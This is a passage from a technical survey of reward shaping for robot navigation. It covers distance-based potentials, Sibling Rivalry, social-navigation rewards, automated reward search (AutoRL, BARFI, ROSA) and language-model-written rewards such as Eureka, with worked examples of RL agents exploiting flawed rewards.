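Computing walking distance requires a map. A program can mark the goal 0, its unobstructed neighbours 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until it has numbered every reachable cell. Dijkstra's algorithm computes the distance when steps have different weights. A designer with such a map already has the shortest route, but training can still be worthwhile because a robot can use a simulator, where the map is available, to learn to find its way from a camera in places where it will have no map.

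### Sibling Rivalry

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested the reward based on final distance in two simulated mazes. In one, a point agent moved through a 10-by-10 maze and observed its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the positions of the walls. In the other, a four-legged robot had to get from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a policy gradient method, did not reach the goal in any of the five training runs on each maze. In the point maze, they consistently ended up in a corridor at the top.

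Their remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, needs no map:

1. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, start and goal.
2. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns minus its final distance from the goal plus its final distance from where the other attempt ended, up to a maximum of zero.
3. The algorithm always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the nearer one only if that attempt reached the goal or if the two ended within a set distance, ε, of each other.

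In the grid above, suppose one attempt stays by the wall. If the other ends anywhere along the passage inside the U, it earns −3, because each cell farther from the goal is also a cell farther from the first attempt. Moving away from the wall therefore no longer lowers its reward. If it reaches the top left corner, it earns −6.3 + 3.6 = −2.7, and if it reaches the cell two above its starting point, it earns −3.6 + 2 = −1.6. In these last two cases, the attempt that stayed by the wall would earn more, −1 or 0, so learning from it would reinforce staying, which the third step prevents.

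The extra reward also fades by itself. Once the agent usually succeeds, a failed attempt tends to have a sibling that ended at the goal, so the failed attempt's two distances cancel. This leaves the original sparse reward of 0 for failure and 1 for success.

With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs on each maze. Trott and colleagues compared it with two methods that use only the sparse reward: a curiosity bonus and goal relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended. In the point maze, the agent found the goal in one of five runs with goal relabelling and did no better with curiosity. In the U-shaped maze, it succeeded in two runs with curiosity. With goal relabelling, it found the goal in three runs but never performed well.

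The U-shaped maze was a hard test for goal relabelling because every goal was at the far end. Earlier work had spread goals throughout the maze, which Trott and colleagues acknowledge makes learning considerably easier. Goal relabelling did well on another of their tasks, in which an agent reproduces a picture by switching pixels on a 13-by-13 grid. Plain distance reward failed on this task even though it has no walls. Early in training, a random switch usually makes the picture worse, so the agents learned never to switch any pixels.

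Sibling Rivalry needs a measure of distance, control over each episode's starting point and goal, and complete episodes between updates. Episodes need not start at exactly the same point, since the method worked as well or better on two tasks when the starting points varied. The method is more sensitive to ε. If ε is too small, the algorithm discards too many of the nearer attempts and the agent progresses slowly towards the goal. If ε is too large, the agent settles into the same local optimum as before. In the longest U-shaped maze tested, success depended strongly on choosing ε carefully, so designers have to tune it most where straight-line distance is most misleading.

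### Testing walking distance

Trott and colleagues mostly gave the distance reward at the end of an episode rather than as a potential, so either the distance measure or the form of the reward could explain the failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, separated these explanations by giving PPO agents straight-line and walking distance in the exact potential form. The agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of wall or lava with one gap. Stepping into lava ended the episode. Each agent had no memory and saw only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 cells around it. The table gives the average success rate over training, with ten runs per entry.

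| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Walking-distance potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7-by-7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5-by-5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7-by-7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5-by-5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Shaping with walking distance helped a great deal in the lava grids, where agents without shaping usually failed because they never found the gap. Shaping with straight-line distance did not help, even though the shortest route in these grids never leads away from the goal, which makes the task milder than the U. An agent heading straight for the goal can reach the lava at a point past the gap, and it then has to turn back.

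With the larger view, straight-line shaping also led to more deaths early in training: 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 29% for walking distance and 23% without shaping. This happened because a final state must have a potential of zero and all the other potentials were negative, so dying raised the potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava immediately earned about 0.5 under straight-line shaping, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The shaping rewards even out over the episode, and lava is never the best choice, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this.

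Shaping based on walking distance did worst in the setting that was easiest without shaping, which had a wall and the smaller view. Three of the ten shaped runs never learned, whereas all ten unshaped runs succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still, like the 0.13 in the grid example. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown. The experiment covers two small tasks and one set of PPO settings.

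Walking distance also worked better than straight-line distance in larger simulations, though the progress rewards there did not have the exact potential form. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes training drones to fly between obstacles using a depth camera. Each version of the reward was tested in 400 flights through eight new scenes. Replacing straight-line distance with walking distance, computed with Dijkstra's algorithm, raised the success rate from 35% to 68% at 5 metres per second, and from zero to 44% at 9 metres per second. The reward required a full map of every training scene, but the drone did not use a map in the test flights.

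Indoor navigation agents commonly train on a reward like the one in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025). The agent earns 2.5 for reaching the goal, loses 0.0001 per step, and gains or loses reward equal to the decrease or increase in its walking distance to the goal. When the researchers removed the distance term, the agent failed completely.

### Paying only for getting closer

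Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents with a reward for every approach to the goal and no penalty for retreats. None learned to reach the goal, and almost every test episode ended in a loop. The simulated bicycle rode in circles under the same kind of reward. A designer without a map might try this reward to get a robot out of the U-shaped wall, because the first steps out would carry no penalty.

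The street-panorama agents in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* could not loop in this way, because each panorama gave an early reward only once, and only while the agent was getting closer to the goal. The researchers describe the extra reward for taking a longer route as slight, but their formula allows a large difference. With panoramas 10 metres apart, an agent that heads directly from 200 metres to 100 metres away collects early rewards totalling 4.5 times the reward for arrival. On a route that gets only 5 metres closer per panorama, the total is 9.5 times the arrival reward, though few streets allow such a route.

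Starting the early rewards farther from the goal made learning easier, but the researchers kept the limit at 200 metres because they worried that the agent, which received its previous reward as an input, would learn to follow rising rewards instead of reading the goal description. To teach longer journeys, they used a curriculum that first placed goals within 500 metres and then extended that distance to as much as 5 kilometres. Random rewards scattered through the city to encourage exploration were ineffective.

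A stricter rule rewards only new records. Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, combine it with a roadmap from a motion planner, a program that computes collision-free paths. The planner scatters points through the free space, connects neighbouring points that have a clear path between them, and finds each point's distance to the goal along these connections. The robot earns a reward whenever its distance to the goal, measured this way, reaches a new low for the episode. Going back and forth earns nothing because it sets no new record. The robot's state has to include the record so far. Otherwise the same move would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, and the learner couldn't tell why.

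Luo and Cai tested a simulated drone and ground robots in mazes where agents trained with straight-line distance or curiosity rewards never succeeded. Agents trained with the roadmap reward succeeded every time, as did those trained with an older method that rewards progress along a single planned path. When Luo and Cai blocked some of the planned paths, the single-path method's success rate fell to zero, while the roadmap method's stayed close to 100%. The roadmap covers the whole space, so agents can still earn rewards along other routes. However, the method requires building the roadmap before training and searching it again for each new goal, and the study included no physical robots.

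### Where the guidance comes from

Several recent methods differ mainly in how much the designer must know in advance. In *Sim4EndoR* (2025), a simulated robot steers a guidewire through blood vessels, where a target can be close in a straight line but lie in another branch. The reward uses Dijkstra distance along a model of the vessels, and this model must exist before training.

The drone in *ScanDreamer* (2026) instead measures walking distance on the map it builds as it flies. Flying into an unknown dead end at first counts as progress. When the drone sees the far wall, the distance on its map jumps, and the penalty for that step cancels the earlier reward. Flying in and out again therefore earns no net reward. This follows the rule for potentials that change during training, because each step compares the new distance on the new map with the old distance on the old map. The method doesn't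 need a map made beforehand, but it assumes that the drone can map its surroundings accurately.

Walking distance also ignores which way the robot is facing. If the robot in the U can only drive forwards and starts facing the wall, it has to turn around before it can leave, and turning does not bring it any closer. Many rewards also penalise turning, so its first useful actions reduce its reward. *ADAPT* (2026) solves this by planning over positions and headings together and counting the remaining actions, including turns, so a turn towards the route counts as progress. This requires a map and a list of the robot's possible movements. *X-NavDP* (2026) discourages robots from approaching the goal in reverse by rewarding progress along the planned route only when they move forwards.

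Some rewards use a complete planned route. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) rewards the robot for passing checkpoints along the route. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses progress along the route as a potential and adds a penalty for straying from it. The designers want the robot to leave the route only when something blocks it, so that people can predict its movements. A potential cannot express that preference, so the penalty is needed, and it is not shaping in the strict sense.

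A rough description of the task can replace a detailed map. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), an expert describes the task as a small set of abstract states and the moves between them. A planner finds the lowest-cost path through these states, and the potential is minus the remaining cost. The agent also receives the next abstract state on the path as a subgoal. After training on mazes with at most one wall, the agent solved more than 90% of new mazes with two or three walls.

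The sketch has to be detailed enough to show the detour. The agent solved a U-shaped maze using a sketch that divided the space into grid cells. It performed poorly with a sketch that treated each room as a single state, because the maze has only one room and the sketch gave almost no guidance. Mistakes in the sketch can also mislead the planner. Jewett and Saisubramanian warn that a simple grid does not show which side of a locked door the agent is on, so the planner may set an impossible subgoal.

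Part of the success came from the subgoals. Without them, an agent with the same potential did equally well in the U-shaped maze, where the layout was fixed, but struggled where the layout changed between episodes.

### Corridors and crowds

A robot that works around people needs a reward that covers more than distance. According to the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), all the studies it covers reward reaching the goal and penalise both collisions and coming uncomfortably close to people. Many also reward progress towards the goal. Other common terms penalise turning, passing close to obstacles and taking time.

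These terms often conflict. In a narrow corridor, every position is close to a wall, so a strong penalty for low clearance can make the corridor look impassable. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes this problem in a drone planner's cost function, where the clearance penalty blocks gaps between obstacles while the straight-line distance to the goal favours paths through them. The remedy is to combine the two terms into one measure of travel time, in which the drone moves more slowly near obstacles. A tight gap then takes longer to cross but stays open, and the planner can compare it with the longer way round.

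Zhang and colleagues tested a similar alternative to wide safety margins. They penalised a drone for approaching an obstacle too fast for the space it had left, so it could fly slowly through a narrow gap without penalty. At 5 metres per second, drones trained this way succeeded in 92.5% of flights, compared with 87% for drones trained with a doubled fixed margin. The doubled margin did not keep drones farther from obstacles on average. But at 9 metres per second, adding the speed-dependent penalty to the Dijkstra reward reduced the success rate from 44% to 37%.

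In a crowd, the main conflict is between making progress and keeping away from people. If the penalties for closeness are too large, the robot may stop and wait because every move looks risky, a failure known as the freezing robot problem. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) attributes most timeouts to this problem. *X-NavDP* penalises a robot for moving less than 0.2 metres in six seconds, which discourages freezing but would also penalise a robot that waits to let a group pass.

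If the reward for progress is too large, the robot pushes through people. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the robot 10 for arriving and 4 for each metre of progress, and subtracts 20 for hitting someone and 0.025 per step. Knox and colleagues' comparison of crashing with staying parked applies here too. On a 12-metre route, a robot that hits a person halfway earns about 24 for its six metres of progress and loses 20 for the collision, which leaves about 4 before the time penalty. A robot that never moves gets only the time penalty.

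The robot can also exploit this reward by stepping back and forth near a person. Within 0.25 metres of someone, a small penalty for closeness replaces the progress term, so the robot isn't penalised there for moving away from its goal. If someone is standing 0.34 metres behind it, the robot loses 0.1 by stepping back 0.1 metres and earns 0.4 by stepping forward again. After two time penalties, it gains 0.25 each time it does this. People in a moving crowd rarely stand still for long enough to make this worthwhile, but a potential-based reward would rule it out.

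*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses a much smaller weight for progress, but the robot can still gain reward on average by taking large risks. It gets 1 for arriving and loses 0.5 for hitting a person. If these are the only two terms counted and a collision ends the attempt, setting off is better than staying put when the robot succeeds more than one time in three, even if it hits someone in all the remaining attempts.

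Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the balance between reward terms matters in *Transformable Gaussian Reward Function for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In an earlier reward function, the penalty for entering a person's predicted path was up to nine times as large as the penalty for being too close to someone, so robots avoided the predicted paths by squeezing past people and sometimes hit them. The researchers replaced the closeness penalty with a bell-shaped curve with separately adjustable height and width, and changed the weight on progress.

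In a simulated space of 12 by 12 metres with 20 people, the average success rate rose from 77% to 94%, and robots spent less of their time in people's way. Successful trips took longer, at 17.6 seconds instead of 14.2. The gain was smaller under a different model of how people walk, with the success rate rising only from 91.6% to 92.9%. The simulated people also ignored the robot, whereas real pedestrians often step aside, so the best weights for a real crowd could be different.

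Zhang and colleagues tuned seven reward weights for their drone by trial and error. AutoRL instead trains many agents to search for good weights automatically, and *EvoNav* (2026) uses language models to write reward functions for robots in crowds.

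## What automatic search for shaping terms costs

AutoRL replaces a designer's trial and error with an *outer loop*, a program that proposes rewards, trains agents on them and uses the results to propose better ones. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) used it to teach a wheeled robot to drive to a nearby point and to follow a path marked by waypoints. The robot measures the distance to obstacles with a laser scanner and chooses a forward speed and a turning speed five times a second.

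### How the search works

In the task of driving to a point, the reward at each step is a weighted sum of six terms that people wrote. The search found the weights.

| Term | Value before weighting | Weight found |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 at every step | −0.446 |
| Distance | Minus the straight-line distance to the goal | 0.333 |
| Collision | 1 when the robot hits something | −0.120 |
| Turning | Minus the turning speed | 0.153 |
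| Clearance | Distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
| Goal | 1 on arrival | 16.081 |

The true objective for this skill is the share of episodes in which the robot gets within a set distance of the goal. For path following, the reward has four terms, and the true objective is the share of waypoints reached.

The search for a reward keeps the size of the neural networks fixed and proceeds as follows:

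1. It picks the first batch of weights at random and trains a new agent on each set.
2. It scores each trained agent on the true objective.
3. It uses the scores so far to choose the next weights, favouring values similar to those that did well.
4. After the last trial, it keeps the reward whose agent scored highest.

AutoRL then fixes this reward and searches over the number of neurons in each layer. It runs the two searches separately because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. With ten possible values for each of the six weights and seven layer sizes, a joint search would have 10¹³ possible combinations, compared with 10⁶ and 10⁷ for the separate searches.

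The search over networks selects the agent with the highest return under the reward it has just found, not the one that does best on the true objective. This is risky because Pan and colleagues found that larger networks can earn more of a faulty reward while doing worse at the task. The selection seems to have worked in this case, since the best path-following agent from the reward search lost some of its skill later in training, while the best one from the network search did not.

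### The bill

A search with n trials on m parallel workers takes n/m times as long as one training run. Adding workers shortens the search, but fewer trials have finished when each new set of weights is chosen, so there are fewer results to guide the choice. With 1,000 workers for 1,000 trials, the search would take only as long as one run, but every set of weights would be chosen at random.

Chiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time. Each trial lasted 5 million steps and took about 12 hours, so the rule gives ten rounds of 12 hours, or five days. The paper reports 12 days and does not explain the difference. The reward search and the network search may have had 1,000 trials each, which would give ten days and double the totals below.

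- **Experience:** 1,000 × 5 million = 5 billion steps
- **Robot time:** 5 billion steps ÷ 5 steps per second = 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years
- **Computing:** 1,000 × 12 hours = 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years on one worker

Even one trial would keep a physical robot busy for more than 11 days, so a search like this has to run in simulation.

A designer who makes 20 attempts by hand, one after another, waits ten days, about as long as the automatic search took. The search uses 50 times as much computing but tries 50 times as many rewards, and nobody has to review the results and choose the next change. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoRL uses a lot of experience, but they think the better policies justify it.

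### What the search gained

| Skill and test | Hand-tuned | AutoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a point, training objective | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Driving to a point, success in new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Following a path, training objective | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Following a path, success in new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

The agents trained in one simulated office of 23 by 18 metres and were tested in three much larger buildings. For driving to a point, the gain of 2.5 percentage points in the new buildings could be chance, because it is less than one standard error if the tests included 100 trips per building. For path following, the failure rate fell from 11.7% to 1.3%, a drop too large to be chance. The paper's headline gains of 23% and 26% are over conventional planners, not over hand-tuned rewards.

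The success rates don't capture all of the improvement. The hand-tuned agents twirled, alternating between driving forwards and backwards, even though the robot's 220-degree scanner cannot see behind it. They took longer routes than the AutoRL agents, and noise hurt their performance more. The test episodes allowed extra time for long routes, which may partly explain why the hand-tuned agents did so much better in the tests than in training. The AutoRL agents drove smoothly forwards. On a physical robot, they completed three runs totalling about 240 metres without a collision.

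### Walking, running and standing up

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, tried the reward search on four standard simulated tasks. In three of them, a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a humanoid had to travel as far as possible. In the fourth, a humanoid had to stand up. The search kept the terms of each task's usual reward, such as speed, effort and survival, and changed only their weights. For comparison, a second search with the same budget of up to 1,000 agents tuned learning settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, instead of the reward.

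With SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, tuning the reward worked better than tuning the settings on all four tasks. With PPO, which learns only from recent experience, tuning the reward worked better on two, the walker and the travelling humanoid. Most gains on the simpler tasks were small, but with SAC the humanoid travelled almost six times as far.

The number of training steps depended heavily on the algorithm. Each SAC agent trained for 2 million steps, so 1,000 agents needed 2 billion. Each PPO agent controlling a humanoid trained for about 158 million steps, which brought the total for 1,000 agents to 158 billion, more than 30 times the total for the navigation search.

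The weights also depended on the algorithm. For the travelling humanoid, when the search selected agents by distance, the weight on speed was 2.7 times the weight on impact with SAC and 0.23 times with PPO. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that rewards can overfit to the algorithm used to tune them, so changing the algorithm may require a new search. It does not prove that each algorithm needs its own weights, because many different weights may work almost equally well.

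#### Sparse rewards in the outer loop

Sparse feedback can be a problem for an outer loop, just as it can for an agent. The obvious true objective for the stand-up task is whether the humanoid reaches its full height of about 1.4 metres. Few agents did, and many got stuck at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. Under a yes-or-no objective, all of these stuck agents would have scored zero, so the search could not have used their scores to identify promising weights.

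Faust and colleagues therefore scored agents by the height they reached, in effect shaping the search's objective. The yes-or-no objective had worked for navigation because some goals were close and easy to reach, so even poor agents sometimes succeeded, which made their scores differ.

The choice of objective changed what the humanoid learned. When the search selected SAC agents by height, the best one rose steadily to just above kneeling. The best agent selected by the task's standard return was the only one to stand up fully, but it kept jumping and falling in a loop. Neither objective was enough to produce what most people would want, a humanoid that stands up and stays up.

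### Learning the shaping during training

An outer loop reduces millions of steps of experience to one score per trial. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues point out in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2023) that this discards information from within the run that could guide the search. Other methods use that information to adjust the shaping while the agent is still learning, so they need far fewer complete training runs.

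#### Potentials learned from many tasks

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) learns a potential function from a family of related tasks, then uses it to speed up learning on new ones. Meta-learning means using experience from many tasks to learn new ones faster.

The method trains one neural network, with parameters θ, to estimate the value of each action. The network calculates this as the value of the state plus an adjustment for the action, and the state value serves as the potential. For each practice task i, the method takes one ordinary Q-learning step away from the shared parameters:

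φᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the network's error on task i, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the step size. The method then moves θ to bring the shared estimates closer to the adjusted estimates, averaged over the practice tasks. The shared network ends up with a rough value for every state, which a few more steps can adapt to a new task.

In one experiment, agents balanced a pole on a cart, with a different pole length in each task. Meta-training ran for 500 rounds of ten tasks each. On 40 new poles, the typical agent that adapted both the potential and its policy reached the maximum score after four updates, while a standard meta-learning method took eight from the same starting network. The potential also helped agents that started with untrained networks, including agents that could apply any amount of force, even though the agents in meta-training had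 only two actions. In grid mazes, shaping again made learning faster on new maps, after meta-training on 800 maps without obstacles and 4,000 with them.

These comparisons count only the updates on the new task. They leave out meta-training, which is worthwhile only if there are enough later tasks. If meta-training takes as much computation as 50 ordinary training runs and halves the computation for each later run, it breaks even after 100 new tasks. A laboratory with a single robot and a single job would use more computation overall. The tasks must also share the same state representation, and the agents must sometimes succeed during training, since otherwise the network has no goal rewards to learn from. Zou and colleagues meet this condition in the mazes by using small grids, where even a poor agent can sometimes reach the goal by chance.

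#### Weights adjusted by two-level optimisation

Two-level optimisation starts with a designer-written shaping reward and learns how much weight to give it. The lower level trains the policy on the combined task and shaping reward. The upper level changes the weights to improve the trained policy's performance on the task reward alone. Hu and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2020. According to Mguni and colleagues, it learns a coefficient for the given shaping reward and alternates between updating the policy and the coefficient.

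The upper level needs to know how the trained policy would change if the weights changed. Suppose a robot's policy has just one parameter, its speed v. The task reward is −(v − 2)², which is highest at a speed of 2, but a mistaken shaping reward, −(v − 6)², favours a speed of 6. If the shaping reward has weight w, the robot learns the speed

v = (2 + 6w)/(1 + w)

With w = 1, the robot settles at a speed of 4. Near this point, lowering w by 0.1 lowers the speed by about 0.1, which raises the task reward by about 0.4. The upper level should therefore lower w. Retraining with w = 0.9 confirms the estimate, since the robot settles at a speed of 3.89 and its task reward rises by 0.41.

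No such formula exists for a neural network. An outer loop could change each weight slightly and retrain, but that takes one extra training run per weight for every adjustment. Gupta and colleagues avoid this in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, whose method is called BARFI. Once training has converged, the average policy update is zero. If the weights change slightly, the policy must shift by just enough to make the update zero again. This gives

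change in policy per change in weights = −H⁻¹A

where H measures how the update responds to the policy's parameters and A measures how it responds to the weights. In the speed example, H is −4 and A is 4, so the result is 1, as before.

For a policy with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries, and inverting it exactly would take a great deal of computation. BARFI approximates the required product without building H, using a short series of less demanding calculations, so its computing time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. It also reuses stored episodes to retrain the policy after each adjustment, starting from the previous policy. Gupta and colleagues tested an alternative that traces the effect of the weights through every policy update. They do not recommend it, because it has to store all of those updates and the computing resources it needs grow with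 their number.

BARFI can give the shaping reward a different weight in each state and add a learned reward. It also adjusts the discount factor and penalises large values. The penalty favours rewards that lead to good behaviour even when the agent looks only a short way ahead, which usually means rewards that arrive soon after the actions they concern.

The main benefit of automatic search is protection against a bad shaping reward. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, Gupta and colleagues rewarded the agent for copying either a good controller or a bad one. Adding this reward directly to the task reward gave a score of 499 with the good controller and 9 with the bad one. BARFI scored 487 and 476, so it did slightly worse with the good controller but far better with the bad one. In a grid with a bonus for entering the central square, agents trained on the sum of the two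 rewards circled there to collect the bonus, while BARFI learned to penalise the square.

Gupta and colleagues report that all their experiments took 15 to 16 years of computing on a single processor thread. That total covers tuning and repeated runs on four small to medium-sized problems, so using the method once takes less. But BARFI has ten settings that the plain learning algorithm does not, including step sizes for the reward weights and the number of policy updates between adjustments. A designer who has to search for good values is running an outer loop again.

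#### A second agent that places the rewards

Mguni and colleagues' method, ROSA, uses two agents. The Controller learns the task, while the Shaper observes the state and decides when to add shaping rewards.

At each step, the Shaper first decides whether to switch shaping on. If it does, it assigns numbers to the current and next states, and the Controller receives the task reward plus

γ × (number for the next state) − (number for the current state)

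These numbers work like potentials that change during training. The Shaper's own reward is whatever the Controller receives, plus a bonus when the Controller visits an unfamiliar state, minus a fixed penalty each time the Shaper switches shaping on. The penalty discourages it from shaping everywhere. In one maze, a version that had to shape every state needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5.

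ROSA needs no outer loop for the shaping reward, and both agents learn from the same experience. But it trains three policies instead of one: one for the Controller, one for the Shaper's on-off decisions and one for the numbers the Shaper chooses. Its main version also trains a network to recognise unfamiliar states. Counting only environment steps leaves out this extra computation, which matters more when the simulation itself needs little.

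In a maze with an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the Controller at first went mostly to the easy goal. The Shaper then learned to place rewards along the path to the harder goal, and the Controller switched to it. ROSA clearly outperformed the best competing method on pole balancing and the video game Gravitar, and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario.

The proof that ROSA preserves the optimal policies requires the Shaper's number to be zero whenever shaping starts or stops, so that the added rewards cancel. The published pseudocode does not show the number being set to zero. It also draws a new number for a state when the robot leaves it, instead of reusing the one drawn when the robot arrived. If the two numbers differ, the added rewards do not cancel, just as when a designer changes a potential at the wrong moment.

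The switching cost also needs tuning for each environment. On a small grid, ROSA worked well only when this cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1. Mguni and colleagues also tuned the weight on added rewards (six values), the chance that shaping switches off (five) and the size of the network that detects unfamiliar states (eight). Trying every combination would take 240 training runs for each value of the switching cost.

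#### When the agent never succeeds

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) builds a dense reward from the agent's past attempts. The method ranks the attempts by the sparse reward they earned, then trains a second network to give each step a reward so that the attempts' totals reproduce the ranking. The agent trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats. This requires storing every attempt as well as running the extra network. In some simulated walking tasks, the agent learned about as quickly as one with a hand-designed dense reward.

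If every attempt has scored zero, however, there is nothing to rank. BARFI has the same difficulty, because it judges its weights by the task reward. During its initial warm-up, the agent follows the designer's shaping reward at full strength, but a bad shaping reward may not lead it to any task reward. ROSA's novelty bonus encourages exploration even before the first success, and in tests on a small grid, removing the bonus reduced ROSA's advantage. These methods can make good use of early successes, but they still need a designer's hint, an exploration bonus or luck to get the first one.

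### When training runs get cheaper

The 2018 AutoRL runs averaged about 116 steps a second, including the time spent updating the networks. Newer simulators can run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. At an assumed 100,000 steps a second, one 5-million-step run would take 50 seconds, and all 5 billion steps would take about 14 hours on one machine.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the learning algorithm can process steps as fast as the simulator produces them. The algorithms that suit many parallel robots also often use far more steps. Faust and colleagues trained each PPO humanoid for 79 times as many steps as each SAC humanoid. At the same assumed speed, 1,000 of those PPO runs would take 18 days. Parallel simulation also doesn't help with tasks that require a physical robot or a slow, detailed simulator.

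When training runs take less compute, the case for an outer loop over more complicated methods is stronger, because an outer loop works with any learning algorithm and needs no second-order calculations. But some designers still tuned weights by hand in 2026, as Zhang and colleagues did for their drone. Research on learned shaping continues with methods such as *SLOPE*, while *EvoNav* keeps the outer loop and uses language models to propose the rewards.

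### What people still have to specify

Automatic search can replace choosing weights by hand. Faust and colleagues found that selecting agents by one simple measure, such as distance travelled, gave results comparable to selecting them by the carefully weighted standard return. A designer who can name a good measure of success may therefore not need to decide how much weight to give effort.

But the designer still chooses that measure, and the search will select anything that raises it. In the navigation experiment, a collision counts against an agent only if it prevents the robot from arriving. The search set the collision penalty without anyone deciding how bad a collision is. For driving to a point, the penalty was 0.12, about a quarter of the time penalty for a single step. For path following with the same robot, it equalled the time penalty for 973 steps.

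The reward for driving to a point also contains a possible loophole. A robot waiting 1.5 metres from the goal, with the nearest obstacle 2 metres away, earns

0.671 × 2 − 0.446 − 0.333 × 1.5 ≈ 0.40

per step. If arriving ends the episode, the robot would earn more by waiting there for nine seconds than it gets for reaching the goal. The trained agents did reach the goal in 90% of training episodes, perhaps because the office had few places with that much clearance. In a warehouse, training on the same reward might produce a robot that waits near its goal. The search showed that the reward worked in one building, which is weaker evidence than a check of the reward itself.

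For path following, the search could alter its own measure of success, because it also tuned how close the robot must get to a waypoint for the waypoint to count. A larger distance raises the score even if the robot drives no better. The search settled on 0.37 metres, which is not extreme, and Chiang and colleagues argue that this distance suits the robot's abilities. But unless the hand-tuned agent faced the same requirement, some of the rise from 0.26 to 0.56 may come from an easier test.

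A search that picks the highest-scoring of many agents also favors lucky ones. Suppose 1,000 agents all have a true success rate of 80% and each makes 50 test attempts. The top scorer will probably succeed at least 48 times, a score of 96%, although it is no better than the rest. Testing the selected agent again in new conditions, as Chiang and colleagues did with their three buildings, corrects for this luck, but it does not correct an objective that leaves something out.

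A designer could add collisions to the objective, for example by scoring each arrival as 1 and each collision as −5. The search would then favor shaping terms that lead to fewer collisions, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. This is the same decision about acceptable risk that Knox and colleagues found designers of driving rewards getting wrong. An advantage of separating the objective from the reward is that this decision is easier to see in an objective with two terms than in a reward with six.

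A search over weights is also limited to the terms it is given. Chiang and colleagues' robot, which learned to drive to a point, could get round a corner but could not reliably get from one room to another, a task they had not designed it for. Its only measure of progress was straight-line distance to the goal, which is misleading when a wall is in the way, whatever weight the term has. A person, or a program that can write new reward terms, has to replace it with the length of a route around the walls.

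## Reward functions written by language models

Reward functions are short programs, so a language model can add new terms to them as well as change their weights. Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system of this kind, keeps AutoRL's outer loop but searches over the reward function's code instead of a fixed list of weights.

### The Eureka loop

A search proceeds as follows:

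1. Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the source code of the environment, without any existing reward. The code shows which variables a reward can use, such as the position of a gripper.
2. The model writes a batch of reward functions in Python, usually as sums of several named terms.
3. Eureka trains a new agent on each reward that runs without errors.
4. It scores every agent on the task metric and keeps the reward whose agent did best.
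5. It sends that reward back to the model with the score and a record of how the value of each term changed during training. The model then writes the next batch.

The record gives the model more information than a score alone. For example, if one term stays flat throughout training, the agent has not learned to affect it, and the model can rescale or replace that term.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of reward design for a simulated arm that presses a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran. After a million steps of training on each, the best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. The best reward had terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and the model revised it after receiving its training record.

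In 2023, rewards that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka had selected each reward by its score on the same metric used in this comparison, an advantage the experts' rewards may not have had. By default, Eureka generates 16 rewards in each of five rounds, so one search takes up to 80 training runs, compared with 1,000 for AutoRL.

### Tree search, roles and a test at equal compute

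Eureka builds each round on the best reward function from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Several later methods keep more of the history.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. To decide which reward to revise next, the search moves down the tree from the root, choosing at each fork the branch with the highest value of

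Q + λ(√(2 log(N + 1)/n) + v)

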